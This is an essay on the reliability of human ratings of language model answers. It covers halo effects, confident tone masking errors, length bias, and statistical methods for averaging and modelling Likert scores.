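Most participants in the Purdue study said that correctness decided their preferences, yet they often failed to notice when an answer was wrong. When they rated an answer 4 out of 5 for correctness, the score may really have measured how correct the answer looked. The other scales have a related problem. If a rater gives an answer a higher completeness score because they enjoy its clear prose, that score partly measures clarity.

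### How confident wording hides errors

*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) reports several experiments on these problems. Crowdworkers rated news summaries, product descriptions and replies to "how to" questions. Most of these texts came from models that are long out of date, so the error rates don't apply to current models, but the experiments are still useful evidence about raters.

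One group of raters checked 900 texts for ten types of error. These included false statements, irrelevant material, repetition, refusal of a reasonable request, and inconsistency, which here means misrepresenting information in the request. A separate group gave the same texts an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. Hosking and colleagues then fitted an equation of the form

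$$\text{overall score} = b_0 - \sum_{k=1}^{10} b_k x_k$$

where $x_k$ is 1 if raters marked error type $k$ and 0 if they didn't, so $b_k$ is the number of points that such an error costs. They used Lasso regression, a method that shrinks all the weights and sets the weakest to zero.

Six error types kept a nonzero weight in the Lasso regression. Refusal had the largest penalty, while false statements and inconsistencies had much smaller ones. The four types with zero weight were also the rarest, and Lasso is most likely to remove rare errors, so the zero weights don't show that raters tolerate harmful content, for example. But rarity can't explain why refusals had a larger penalty than false statements, because refusals were rarer. Raters marked them in about 2% of texts and false statements in about 6%.

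Different people marked the errors and gave the overall scores, so no single rater's general impression could have produced both. The low weight for false statements is still ambiguous, because the scorers may have missed the false statements or noticed them and not cared much.

To test whether raters could judge each type of error separately, Hosking and colleagues included texts that a model had written for a different request. A rater might see a request to summarise one article, followed by a summary of another. Such a text should get a bad mark for relevance, but it is no more likely than any other to state something false or contradict itself. The instructions told raters that correct but irrelevant information should pass on factuality. Raters still marked more factual errors and self-contradictions in the swapped texts, though not more repetition or formatting errors.

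This pattern makes sense if raters fall back on their general impression when checking is hard. Raters can see that a list repeats an item, but they have to look up a fact to check it, and a rater who already thinks the text is bad may assume its facts are wrong. Some raters may instead have compared the swapped summary with the article on their screen and marked every mismatch as false. They would have misread the instructions, but the factuality scores would be just as unreliable.

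In another experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the models a hidden instruction to write either cautiously and uncertainly or authoritatively and persuasively. Crowdworkers marked errors in the resulting texts, and the authors carefully checked a subset. The table excludes refusals.

| Hidden instruction | Texts with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | Texts with factual errors, according to the authors |
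|---|---|---|
| Write cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Write authoritatively | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers found fewer errors in more confident writing. The authors' own count found more, but their percentages appear to come from only 50 or 60 texts per instruction (24.6% is 14 out of 57, for instance), so that rise could be chance. The crowdworkers' trend is less likely to be chance, since they marked about 300 texts per instruction. But they would be right only if the authoritative texts contained about a third as many errors as the cautious ones, and nothing in the authors' count supports that.

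The comparison has two weaknesses. The authors knew what they hoped to find, and the instructions changed the length of the texts as well as their tone. The cautious texts tended to be shorter, which gave the models fewer chances to be wrong.

Even without any instruction about tone, crowdworkers found only about a fifth as many factual errors as the authors did. The pay may help explain this. Crowdworkers received £0.60 for checking a pair of texts, and their median earnings were over £13 an hour, which suggests that a typical pair took less than three minutes. That left little time to look up facts on Google or Wikipedia, as they had been instructed to do.

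High agreement between raters does not rule out this kind of failure, because two raters who both overlook a false statement also agree. In the experiment with ten error types, Hosking and colleagues considered raters' agreement about factual errors good (0.64 on a measure similar to kappa), but some of that agreement could come from errors that both raters missed.

Assertiveness also had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality scores. This figure probably exaggerates the effect of tone. Raters judged how "assertive and persuasive" a text was, and a persuasive answer is close to a good one. The cautious instruction also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. Refusals are both unassertive and unhelpful, so they would have strengthened the correlation if the calculation included them. Hosking and colleagues say that the direction of cause is unclear.

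Jahan and colleagues later found that factuality had only a moderate influence on people's choices. This fits the low weight for false statements, but it doesn't show whether confident wording hides them. Repeating the assertiveness experiment with current models would be valuable because the result could go either way. If a newer model sounds confident mainly when it is right, raters who trust its tone will make fewer mistakes than the crowdworkers did in 2023, but the errors that remain may be harder to spot.

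### The halo effect

The swapped texts are an example of a halo effect, in which a bad general impression affected the ratings of separate qualities. The American psychologist Edward Thorndike named the effect in 1920, after studying the ratings that military officers gave their men. The textbook *Procedures in employment psychology* reports some of his figures, including one judge's ratings of 137 aviation cadets. The ratings for intelligence correlated at 0.58 with those for leadership, 0.64 with character and 0.51 with physique. Intelligence and physique seem unlikely to be so closely connected. Thorndike thought that the officers saw a man as generally good or generally inferior, and let that opinion affect every rating.

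People seem largely unaware that how much they like someone affects their ratings of that person's specific qualities. In one experiment, psychologists showed students one of two filmed interviews with the same college instructor, who was friendly in one film and cold in the other. Students who saw the cold version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent more irritating, although these were the same in both films. They denied that disliking him had affected these ratings, and some thought that finding these traits irritating had made them dislike him.

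Raters may even form an impression before they read an answer. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) argues that users' evaluations of language models reflect the users' expectations more than the models' performance.

Thorndike had reason to distrust a high correlation because he had picked qualities that should have little to do with each other. Researchers who study answers can rarely pick such unrelated qualities. Someone who tries to explain an answer clearly may also try to make it complete, so clarity and completeness could be correlated in the answers themselves.

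A simple model shows why the correlation alone can't settle the matter. Suppose a rater's score for each of two aspects is the answer's real quality on that aspect plus $h$ times the rater's general impression. Suppose also that the real qualities have a correlation of $\rho$, that the impression is unrelated to them, and that all three vary by the same amount. Then the two scores have a correlation of

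$$r_{\text{same rater}} = \frac{\rho + h^2}{1 + h^2}$$

If a study finds a correlation of 0.7 between two scores, the qualities themselves may have a correlation of 0.7 with no halo ($h = 0$), a correlation of 0.4 with a fairly strong halo ($h = 1$), or no correlation with an even stronger halo ($h \approx 1.53$). A low correlation isn't conclusive either, because carelessness adds random noise to both scores, which can hide a halo.

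Researchers still sometimes read such correlations as causes. In *Putting HUMANS first*, Gan, Held and Yang (2026) had people talk to a voice assistant for ten minutes and then rate it on overall satisfaction and four other scales. Across 776 conversations, satisfaction correlated at 0.77 with response quality and 0.78 with effectiveness, but only 0.63 with naturalness. Gan and colleagues concluded that quality and effectiveness "drive satisfaction most strongly". But the same person filled in all five scales after each conversation, so a satisfied user could have given high marks on all of them. Robotic speech was also the most common complaint in dissatisfied users' written comments, which suggests that naturalness may matter more than its lower correlation implies.

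Older research on workplace ratings suggests that the correlation is an even worse guide than the formula implies. In *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?*, people rated sets of video recordings that differed widely in how strongly the real qualities were correlated. These differences had only a small effect on the correlations between the ratings, and the effect was reliable only when the differences were extreme. *Nature and consequences of halo error* (1993) proposes that applied researchers stop using statistical measures of halo as outcomes, because these measures mix real correlations with illusory ones.

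More sophisticated statistics have not solved the problem. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) estimated halo from the correlations between aspect scores that remained after accounting for essay quality and rater strictness. For the same trained human raters, the estimates ranged from 0.00 to 0.26 when the statistical model included only people, and from 0.36 to 0.59 when it also included AI judges. Halo estimates from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

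### What one rater's scores add

Bannò, Knill and Gales (2026), in *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment*, studied whether a rater's aspect scores contain anything that the overall score does not. They used 140 English essays, nearly all by Asian learners of the language. They combined the scores of the 12 most consistent of 80 trained raters into a reference score for overall quality and for each of ten aspects, then checked how well a single rater's scores matched these references.

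| Aspect in the reference | Correlation with one rater's score for that aspect | Correlation with one rater's overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | 0.737 | 0.763 |
| Logicality | 0.723 | 0.762 |
| Willingness to communicate | 0.696 | 0.750 |

A rater's overall score predicted how logical the panel found an essay slightly better than the same rater's logicality score did. A halo effect could produce this result, but so could a real connection between the qualities. If good essays are good in every way, an overall score is a reasonable measure of each aspect, and raters seem to find it easier to give consistently. The raters also gave their overall score first, which may have encouraged them to repeat it for the individual aspects.

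Bannò and colleagues therefore suggest putting all the aspects on a common scale and subtracting each text's average from its aspect scores. This removes the general impression along with the general quality. If a rater gives the model answer about arrays 5 for clarity, 5 for completeness and 2 for conciseness, the average is 4 and the adjusted scores are +1, +1 and −2. A rater who gave it 4, 4 and 1 would have the same adjusted scores, because both raters put conciseness three points below the other aspects.

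This test gives a more encouraging result for the essays. Bannò and colleagues checked whether a single rater picked out the same relative weaknesses and strengths as the panel. On their accuracy measure, flagging every aspect would score about 12 out of 100, while the average rater scored 31 for weaknesses and 35 for strengths. These scores are slightly inflated because each rater was also on the panel. Still, raters evidently noticed some differences between aspects. One person's judgment of those differences was unreliable, but combining two raters improved it.

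### Designs that can detect a halo

The most direct test is to change one quality of an answer and keep the others the same. A researcher could take the model answer about arrays and correct its false sentence, so that it says the code fails if either array is null. Half the raters would see the original and half the corrected version. If those who see the false sentence give lower scores for readability, their opinion of the answer's correctness has probably affected their readability scores. To test whether readability affects correctness scores, the researcher would make the prose clumsy without changing the code or the claims, then ask about correctness. Any consistent difference between the groups would be an effect of the prose.

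Hosking and colleagues used a similar design, but their hidden instructions let the model rewrite the whole answer, including the facts. Editing answers by hand takes longer but gives a cleaner comparison. It also requires care, because even a small edit can change more than one quality. For example, adding the missing imports to the human answer makes it more complete but slightly less concise.

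Researchers can also give each aspect to a different rater. If one person rates clarity and another rates completeness, a private impression can't affect both scores. In the simple model above, the correlation between two raters' scores would be

$$r_{\text{different raters}} = \frac{\rho}{1 + h^2}$$

This design can distinguish between explanations that look identical when one person fills in the whole form:

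| Real correlation between the qualities | Strength of the impression, $h$ | Same rater | Different raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 1.53 | 0.70 | 0.00 |

The main limitation of using separate raters is that it detects only impressions that differ from rater to rater. If tidy headings impress everybody, the person rating completeness and the person rating clarity will both give higher scores, and the correlation between their scores will stay high. This matters a lot for model answers, because most raters may like their polish. Using separate raters therefore doesn't replace editing the answers.

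A cheaper option is to have the same rater score each aspect separately. Sunkavalli found that asking AI judges to score each aspect in a separate request roughly halved the typical halo estimate, from 0.31 to 0.16. This may help less with people, because they remember an answer they rated a minute earlier. Spreading the questions over several days would help, but few research teams could afford it.

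The order of the questions matters too. Hosking and colleagues collected overall scores from raters who had just checked a text for errors and from raters who had not. The first group's scores matched the marked errors more closely. Some of this may be a halo effect, since these raters made both judgments. But checking may also have drawn their attention to faults they would otherwise have ignored.

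The change may have lowered the scores of the human-written texts in the study. They averaged 3.62 without the error check, third among the five sources, and 3.50 after it, last by 0.01. These differences are too small to prove anything, but a shift of this size could change the result of a close comparison between model and human answers. Researchers can measure the effect by asking half the raters for an overall judgment first and the other half for aspect ratings first. If the winner depends on the order, they should report both results.

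### Length, formatting and what people say they value

Experiments with edited answers show what can influence raters, but not how much those influences matter in ordinary use. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on how much they matter. Its analysis covers 1,396 people and 29,347 responses from PRISM, a public dataset in which people from many countries first said what they valued in an AI's responses and then rated responses from 21 language models. PRISM contains no human answers and dates from late 2023, so it can't show how people compare models with human experts or how they react to today's models.

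Each participant rated the importance of qualities such as factuality, helpfulness and creativity on a scale from 0 to 100. Helpfulness and factuality averaged highest, at about 90. Participants then started several conversations. In each, up to four models replied to the opening message, and the participant scored each response from 1 to 100. Chen and colleagues compared responses to the same message, so the difficulty of the question and the participant's general strictness could not affect the results.

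Software measured 12 features of each response. Seven were meant to stand for the qualities in the survey. For example, the number of figures and capitalised words per 100 words stood for being factual and informative, and similarity in meaning to the participant's message stood for helpfulness. The survey had not mentioned the other five, which included length, formatting and refusal language.

| Feature | Difference in score for a typical (one standard deviation) increase in the feature |
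|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 |
| Similarity to the message | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 |
| Coherence (absence of obvious defects) | +1.58 |
| Phrases expressing caution | +0.05 |
| Refusal or "as an AI" language | −2.14 |

Length had the strongest association with scores. Together, the five features that nobody had asked about explained at least as much of the variation in scores as the seven that stood for people's stated values. The model that wrote the response and the response's position on the screen accounted for 19.5% of the variation among responses to the same message, and adding all 12 features raised this only to 25.6%.

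In Chen and colleagues' study, participants rewarded the qualities they said they valued, at least as people perceived them, so it is too simple to conclude that people say they want facts but reward long answers. Participants who considered a quality especially important gave higher scores to models that other participants had perceived as strong on it. This relationship disappeared when Chen and colleagues deliberately matched people's priorities with the wrong qualities. Participants who considered a quality especially important did not give noticeably more weight to the software's measure of it, but that measure was often poor. For example, a response can be full of names and numbers and still be wrong.

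Participants, however, tended to see longer responses as more factual and informative, and responses with lists as more helpful. This may be the most useful result for anyone designing a rating form. People use length as one cue to how informative an answer is, so a rater can sincerely try to judge informativeness and still reward length.

Whether that is a mistake depends on what the extra words contained, and Chen and colleagues did not independently check accuracy. The median response was only 57 words long, so another sentence may well add something useful. The data cover general conversation, including many discussions of values and controversial topics, so the association with length may be quite different for programming questions.

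Asking raters for their reasons may not show what influenced their choices. In PRISM, the reasons people gave for a choice closely matched how they had rated the chosen response on the same quality, but were only weakly related to its length. A participant who said they chose a response because it was "informative" may really have seen it that way without knowing what made it seem so. The same caution applies to the explanations that experts and crowdworkers wrote for the long-form answers discussed earlier.

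Concrete comments were more informative. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones. Researchers who want to know whether raters like an answer's length should ask about length, not infer it from a general statement of what raters value.

### When rewarding style is reasonable

Style can reasonably influence an overall preference, because an answer is of little use to someone who can't follow it. A beginner may get more from the longer answer about arrays, despite its false sentence. Headings help readers find the part they need, and a confident tone can spare them pointless qualifications. A rater who rewards these things may be judging usefulness quite accurately.

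A made-up example shows how far this argument goes. Let $u$ be the chance that the asker can follow an answer and $p$ the chance that it is correct. Acting on a correct answer is worth 1, acting on a wrong one costs $c$, and an answer that the asker can't follow is worth nothing. The expected value of the answer is then

$$u\,[\,p - c(1 - p)\,]$$

Suppose human answers are correct 95% of the time and the asker can follow 60% of them, while model answers are correct 80% of the time and the asker can follow 90% of them. If a wrong answer does no harm, a model answer is worth 0.72 on average and a human answer 0.57, so preferring the clearer one is sensible. The two are equal when $c$ is 1, meaning that a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good. If $c$ is 3, a human answer is worth 0.48 and a model answer 0.18.

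The defence of style is therefore strongest when mistakes are obvious and do little harm. If a snippet fails to compile, the programmer loses a minute and tries something else. The false sentence about null arrays is more dangerous, because the code works until an array is null, which may be months later, after the programmer has forgotten where the code came from. The clear explanation makes this worse because it leads the reader not to check.

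The defence also works only if style is a reliable sign of something useful. Confidence would be helpful if confident answers were more often correct, but Hosking and colleagues checked the authoritative texts themselves and found no sign of this. A longer answer deserves credit for an extra step or a relevant warning, but not for restating the question. Hosking and colleagues' raters liked longer texts only until repetition became a problem, and the engineers in Hu and colleagues' study marked most model answers to hardware questions as verbose.

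The defence never applies to a scale meant to measure correctness. Someone deciding whether to trust a model with medical or financial questions needs to know how often it is wrong, however pleasant its answers are to read. If clear prose raises the correctness score, a reader who gives correctness extra weight will also give extra weight to the prose.

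## When ratings can be averaged

Even if raters judged each quality perfectly, researchers would still have to turn their scores into a result. Suppose three raters score 50 model answers for readability and correctness. That makes 300 scores, and a study might report a mean of 3.9 for the model answers and 3.7 for the human ones. Each of these numbers merges three averages that rest on different assumptions:

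- Averaging over answers assumes that the steps on the scale are equal, so that a 5 and a 3 are together worth as much as two 4s.
- Averaging over raters assumes that a 4 from one person means the same as a 4 from another.
- Averaging over aspects assumes that a point of readability is worth as much as a point of correctness.

### A mean rating as expected utility

*The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, by Kawin Ethayarajh and Dan Jurafsky, uses economic theory to work out when mean ratings reflect people's preferences. They treat a system that writes text as a lottery, which is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Someone who puts a question to a language model gets one answer out of the many it might have written. Each answer $x$ has a utility $u(x)$, a number for how good it is to a given rater. If ratings measure utility, the mean rating of a sample of answers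 estimates the system's expected utility:

$$E[u(X)] = \sum_x p(x)\,u(x)$$

Expected utility matters because of a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If a person's preferences between lotteries meet four conditions, then for some choice of $u$ they always prefer the lottery with the higher expected utility. The first two conditions are that the person can compare any two lotteries and that their preferences don't run in circles. The third is that if one lottery ranks between two others, some mixture of those two is exactly as good as the one in between. The fourth is that mixing the same amount of a third lottery into two others doesn't change which of the two they prefer.

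Ethayarajh and Jurafsky doubt the last condition. A company may prefer one of two systems that never write anything offensive. But if some offensive text is mixed into the output of both, the company may find both unusable and stop caring which is better. An economist could reply that the company is no longer choosing between the two mixtures, since it would use neither. But the example does point to a practical weakness of mean ratings, because even a disastrous answer can only get the lowest possible score. If 99 model answers get a 5 and the hundredth gets a 1 because it wipes the asker's disk, the mean is still 4.96, which is higher than the mean for a hundred harmless human answers that average 4.9.

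### How rounding can reverse a comparison

Expected utility requires a scale on which the sizes of differences are meaningful. The categories of a Likert item are ordered but not necessarily equally spaced. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky cite a 2019 survey in which 31 of 38 papers on machine-written text treated the categories as equally spaced, and only one gave a reason.

Equal steps don't remove the problem entirely, because a rating is also a rounded number. Suppose raters round each answer's utility up to the next whole number:

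| | Utility of two answers | Mean utility | Ratings | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 2.0 and 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 and 2 | 2.0 |
| System Y | 1.1 and 2.1 | 1.6 | 2 and 3 | 2.5 |

X is better on average but has the lower mean rating. Let $r$ be the amount that rounding adds to an answer. It adds nothing to X's answers and 0.9 to each of Y's. If X has the higher expected utility, the mean ratings point the wrong way whenever

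$$E[u(X)] - E[u(Y)] < E[r(Y)] - E[r(X)]$$

Here the left side is 0.4 and the right side is 0.9. Rounding up always adds less than 1, so it can reverse a comparison only if the two systems are less than one point apart. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky note that gaps this small are common, since new systems are often small improvements on old ones. Rounding to the nearest whole number can also reverse a comparison. For example, utilities of 2.4 and 2.4 have a higher average than 1.6 and 2.6 before rounding, but a lower one after.

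This example is rather contrived, though, because it needs the utilities of all Y's answers to fall just above a whole number. The utilities of 50 real answers will usually be more scattered, so rounding up would add about half a point to each system's average and mostly cancel out in the comparison.

Unequal steps between scores are a greater worry, because collecting more answers doesn't cancel them. On the completeness scale suggested earlier, a 4 means the asker can run the code, and a 5 adds enough explanation to adapt it. If two model answers score 3 and 5 and two human answers both score 4, each pair averages 4. A programmer who mainly needs running code might value the five scores at 1, 2, 3, 6 and 7, so the human answers would average 6 and the model answers 5. A student who mainly needs explanations might value them at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7, so the model answers would average 5 and the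 human answers 4.

Williams (2021), in *Levels of measurement and statistical analyses*, traces the rule behind this objection to the psychologist S. S. Stevens. If researchers know only the order of the categories, any set of numbers that keeps the order records the same information. Stevens therefore thought they should avoid statistics whose results can change with the set of numbers they choose, such as a comparison of means.

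### Raters who use different parts of the scale

Strict and lenient raters can distort a comparison if they score different answers. The usual remedy is to have each rater score both answers and then use the difference between the two scores. A rater who takes a point off every answer doesn't change that difference.

Subtraction doesn't help when raters spread their scores differently. Suppose two raters have equally strong but opposite preferences:

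| | Model answer | Human answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 5 | 1 | +4 |
| Rater 2 | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| Mean | 4.0 | 2.5 | +1.5 |

The model answer wins by 1.5 points only because rater 1 uses more of the scale. When every rater scores both answers, averaging the raters' differences gives the same result as subtracting one answer's mean score from the other's, so pairing makes the result more precise but doesn't change which answer wins.

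Some tests for paired scores also assume equal steps, including the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which many researchers consider safe for Likert items (Syiem and Velloso, 2026, *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*). The Wilcoxon test ranks the differences by size, so it treats a move from 1 to 2 as equal to a move from 4 to 5. In 94 papers from a 2024 conference on human-computer interaction, 319 of 527 tests on ordered data assumed equal steps. Counting only which answer each rater scored higher avoids the assumption but discards the size of the difference.

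Researchers could divide each rater's scores by that rater's spread. This would help in the example, but it would also shrink the scores of someone who had in fact seen one superb answer and one terrible one. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky extend an earlier proof that ratings can be pooled if raters agree on the best and worst possible outcomes and assign them the same two numbers. In machine translation, a correct and an incorrect reference translation might serve as these outcomes. For programming questions, a useless answer is easy to supply, but the best possible answer is harder because a beginner and an expert would want different ones.

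### Weights on readability and correctness

Averaging over aspects requires choosing weights, and equal weights are a choice too. Suppose the model answers average 4.5 for readability and 3.0 for correctness, while the human answers average 3.3 and 4.0.

| Weight on correctness | Model answers | Human answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.75 | 3.65 |
| 60% | 3.60 | 3.72 |
| 80% | 3.30 | 3.86 |

A modest change from 50% to 60% is enough to reverse the result. The weight at which the two sides tie is

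$$w^* = \frac{\text{readability lead}}{\text{readability lead} + \text{correctness lead}} = \frac{1.2}{1.2 + 1.0} \approx 0.55$$

This break-even weight is more useful than either composite score because readers can see from it that the human answers score higher if correctness gets more than about 55% of the weight.

The list of aspects on a form can also set the weights by accident. If the researchers added items for clarity and tone, a plain average would give correctness a weight of only 25%. If both items received the same scores as readability, the model's lead would grow from 0.10 to 0.65 without any new information about correctness. When the extra items mostly repeat one general impression, that impression gets most of the weight.

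Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommend that researchers who collect aspect ratings also ask raters directly which system they prefer.

### Asking raters to compare whole systems

In their own alternative, system-level probabilistic assessment, raters don't score single texts. Each rater reads several outputs from two systems and estimates, from 0 to 100, the chance that one system is better than the other. Researchers average these estimates and test whether the average differs from 50%. Raters decide for themselves how much one terrible output should count against several good ones.

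Ethayarajh and Jurafsky tested this on short stories. For each of five prompts, 90 crowdworkers read one story by a person and one by each of four versions of GPT-3 (ada, babbage, curie and davinci, from smallest to largest). The crowdworkers estimated probabilities for five pairs of writers, then rated one story by each writer from 1 to 5.

| Comparison | Expected preference | Average estimated chance that the first writer is better | Difference in mean rating |
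|---|---|---|---|
| babbage and ada | babbage | 68.8% | +0.64 |
| curie and babbage | curie | 63.0% | +0.32 (not significant) |
| davinci and curie | davinci | 57.5% | +0.24 (not significant) |
| ada and human | human | 42.0% | −0.82 |
| human and davinci | neither | 54.4% (not significant) | −0.39 |

At the 10% significance level, the estimates matched all five expectations and the mean ratings matched only two. At the more usual 5% level, the estimates would no longer show a preference for human stories over ada's, and the ratings would no longer show a preference for davinci's stories over human ones. The estimates would then match four expectations and the ratings three. The mean ratings for curie and davinci also differed in the expected direction, so those two misses reflect a lack of precision rather than a reversal.

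The mean ratings were also at a disadvantage because raters rated only one story by each writer but based their estimates on five, so a single weak story could distort the ratings more. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky reply that all their tests had close to a 100% chance of detecting differences of the size observed, even at a very strict threshold. That can't be right for the two differences that weren't significant, because a test that almost always detects differences of that size would have found them significant.

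The expected orderings aren't all sound either. It's reasonable to expect larger models in the same family to write better stories. There is much less reason to expect readers to have no preference between davinci's stories and people's, because that expectation comes from earlier work in which readers couldn't tell the two apart. Readers who can't tell who wrote two stories may still prefer one of them. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also cut the human stories to no more than the length of the longest machine-written one, so some may have stopped before the ending, and raters who scored davinci's stories higher may have been right.

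Raters also gave babbage a 69% chance of being better than ada but gave the human writer only 58%, which is odd because human stories should beat ada's more clearly than babbage's do if they are as good as davinci's. The wording may explain this, since the expected loser was named first in the ada–human question, while the larger model or the human was named first in the others. If raters tend to favour whichever writer is named first, the estimates for the other four pairs are too high and the human lead over ada is too low. In a separate experiment with images, raters who gave inconsistent estimates were more willing to call a system better than worse. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky excluded such raters from that experiment, which together with their other exclusions left 29 of 60, but they didn't apply this check to the stories.

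So the experiment is fairly weak evidence against mean ratings. The method may still suit some purposes, such as choosing one of two models for a team of programmers, who could read a batch of answers from each. It is less suited to comparing a model with Stack Overflow, because Stack Overflow's answers come from thousands of people with different habits.

The percentages measure how sure raters are, so raters can give close to 100% to an answer with a small but obvious advantage. In the image experiment, raters generally became surer as they saw more examples, so a 70% based on five answers isn't comparable with a 70% based on twenty. Percentages also don't fully solve the problem of pooling raters, because a cautious person may say 60% and a bold one 95% on the same evidence.

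### The defence of means

Researchers have argued about averaging Likert items for decades, and many defend it. *Crowd-sourcing NLG Data* (2016), for example, justified its use of means by quoting a claim that researchers can do this "with no fear of coming to the wrong conclusion". Defenders argue that standard tests work well even when ratings aren't normally distributed. The simulation study *The reliability of parametric methods in the case of rating scales* found that these tests lose only a little power on rating scales, which samples about 25% larger should offset.

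Such results show that researchers can use a test to judge whether a difference in mean ratings is due to chance, but not that the answers with the higher mean are better. Williams draws a similar distinction. He advises researchers to check the assumptions that statistical tests do make instead of simply following Stevens' rules, because those assumptions rarely concern levels of measurement. But he rejects the popular defence that adding several Likert items produces a scale with equal steps. The total may follow a smoother distribution, but that doesn't show that any two steps are equal.

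A better defence is that every alternative also has doubtful assumptions. *Why Ordinal Variables Can (Almost) Always Be Treated as Continuous Variables* (2020) is about factor analysis, a method for finding common causes behind correlated answers, but its argument applies here too. Models for ordered data usually estimate the distances between categories from how often people use each one, assuming that the scores reflect an underlying quantity with a bell-shaped distribution. The paper argues that the resulting distances are as implausible as equal ones. For items with three to six categories, it considers either approach defensible.

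The choice between rating and ranking often matters little in practice. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) had people judge summaries both on a Likert scale and by ranking them, and the two methods put the systems in compatible orders. Researchers need a way to recognise the cases where the choice does matter.

### Reporting the whole distribution

The simplest way is to publish how often each source received each score. These ratings are invented:

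| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human answers | 9% | 7% | 9% | 12% | 63% | 4.13 |
| Model answers | 0% | 1% | 9% | 30% | 60% | 4.49 |

The mean of a five-point scale is the same as

$$1 + P(\ge 2) + P(\ge 3) + P(\ge 4) + P(5)$$

where each $P$ is the share of answers that reach that score. This makes the assumption of equal steps easy to see, because all four shares count equally. If one source leads on all four, it has the higher mean whatever the steps are worth, and the argument about spacing is irrelevant.

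In the table, the model answers lead by 9, 15 and 15 percentage points on the first three shares, and the human answers lead by 3 points on the last. The human answers would average higher only if the step from 4 to 5 were worth more than 13 times as much as each of the other steps. Few readers would accept that, so the model's higher mean is a fair summary. But the mean doesn't show that 9% of the human answers got the lowest score, which an asker might want to know.

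### Ordinal regression

A more elaborate option is ordinal regression, which treats each score as a sign of a hidden quality on a continuous scale. The scale is divided into categories by cutpoints, which don't have to be evenly spaced. In Syiem and Velloso's example, quality follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1). If 10% of the scores are 1, the first cutpoint is at −1.28, because 10% of the curve lies below it. If another 15% are 2, the next cutpoint is at −0.67.

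Suppose those are the scores of the human answers, and the model answers are better by an amount $\beta$. With $\tau_k$ as the cutpoint above category $k$, and $\Phi(z)$ as the share of the curve below $z$, the chance that a model answer gets a score of $k$ is

$$P(k) = \Phi(\tau_k - \beta) - \Phi(\tau_{k-1} - \beta)$$

If $\beta$ is 0.5, the share of 1s falls from 10% to about 4% and the share of 2s from 15% to about 8%. In a real study, the software estimates $\beta$ and the cutpoints together from the scores, and it can also allow for differences between raters and between questions. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022) used such a model because each participant had given several ratings and the points on the scale might not be evenly spaced.

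An ordinal model may also save money by requiring fewer texts. Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, simulated comparisons of two systems and found that an ordinal model with 50 texts per system detected real differences about as often as an ordinary linear model with 100. But they generated the scores from an ordinal model, which gave that method an advantage, and a different simulation could favour the linear model.

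The two approaches can disagree about which source is better. *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* (2018), by Torrin Liddell and John Kruschke, compares the ratings of two films and finds that the means strongly favor one while an ordinal model strongly favors the other. The same could happen with the invented ratings above. They are almost exactly what an ordinal model would predict with cutpoints at 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5 if the human answers had a mean quality of 5.5 and a standard deviation of 3, and the model answers had a mean of 4.75 and a standard deviation of 1. An ordinal model with a separate spread for each source would therefore rank the human answers higher.

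It would do so because the low scores show that human answers vary a lot, and a symmetrical bell curve that wide also places many human answers far above what a 5 can express. They may be that good, in which case the mean rating hides something important. But the ratings don't show how much better than a 5 any answer is, so the human lead depends on the assumed shape of the curve. Liddell and Kruschke recommend ordinal models partly because there is no sure way to detect from an analysis of means that it has gone wrong. That is a good reason to run both analyses, but the ordinal model isn't automatically right when they disagree.

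Ordinal models can also estimate how strict each rater is. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses a version called the many-facet Rasch model:

$$\log \frac{P(c+1)}{P(c)} = \theta - \rho - \delta - \tau_c$$

Here $\theta$ is the quality of the text, $\rho$ the strictness of the rater, $\delta$ the difficulty of scoring well on the aspect, and $\tau_c$ the threshold between scores $c$ and $c+1$. If the right side is 1 for a rater of average strictness, that rater is about 2.7 times as likely to give a 4 as a 3. A rater who is stricter by 1 is equally likely to give either score. Researchers can use the model to distinguish a strict rater from a poor batch of answers only if raters' assignments overlap, so they must plan the overlap in advance.

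Adjusting for differences between raters can change a ranking. In *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) reanalysed scores that 15 raters had given to news summaries from 19 sources, including people. T5 had the highest mean rating of the trained models. After the adjustment, two smaller models trained on human feedback scored above both T5 and the human-written summaries. However, they fitted the Rasch model to each source separately, so the 19 sets of scores may not share a common zero. The new ranking is therefore tentative, and Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish describe the work as a proof of concept.

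Rasch models can also reveal a badly designed scale. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine language models answer questions about hateful comments. On a question about violence, the models agreed well (0.76 on a measure where 1 is perfect), but the thresholds between the five answer categories were out of order. Raters can evidently agree without treating the categories as successive steps, in which case averaging their ratings makes little sense.

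### Leaving aspects uncombined

The Rasch model above gives each text a single quality, $\theta$, for all aspects. It can represent an answer that is readable but wrong only as a middling answer with surprising scores. Researchers who care about that difference should analyse readability and correctness separately. If one source leads on both, they don't need weights. Otherwise, they can report the break-even weight.

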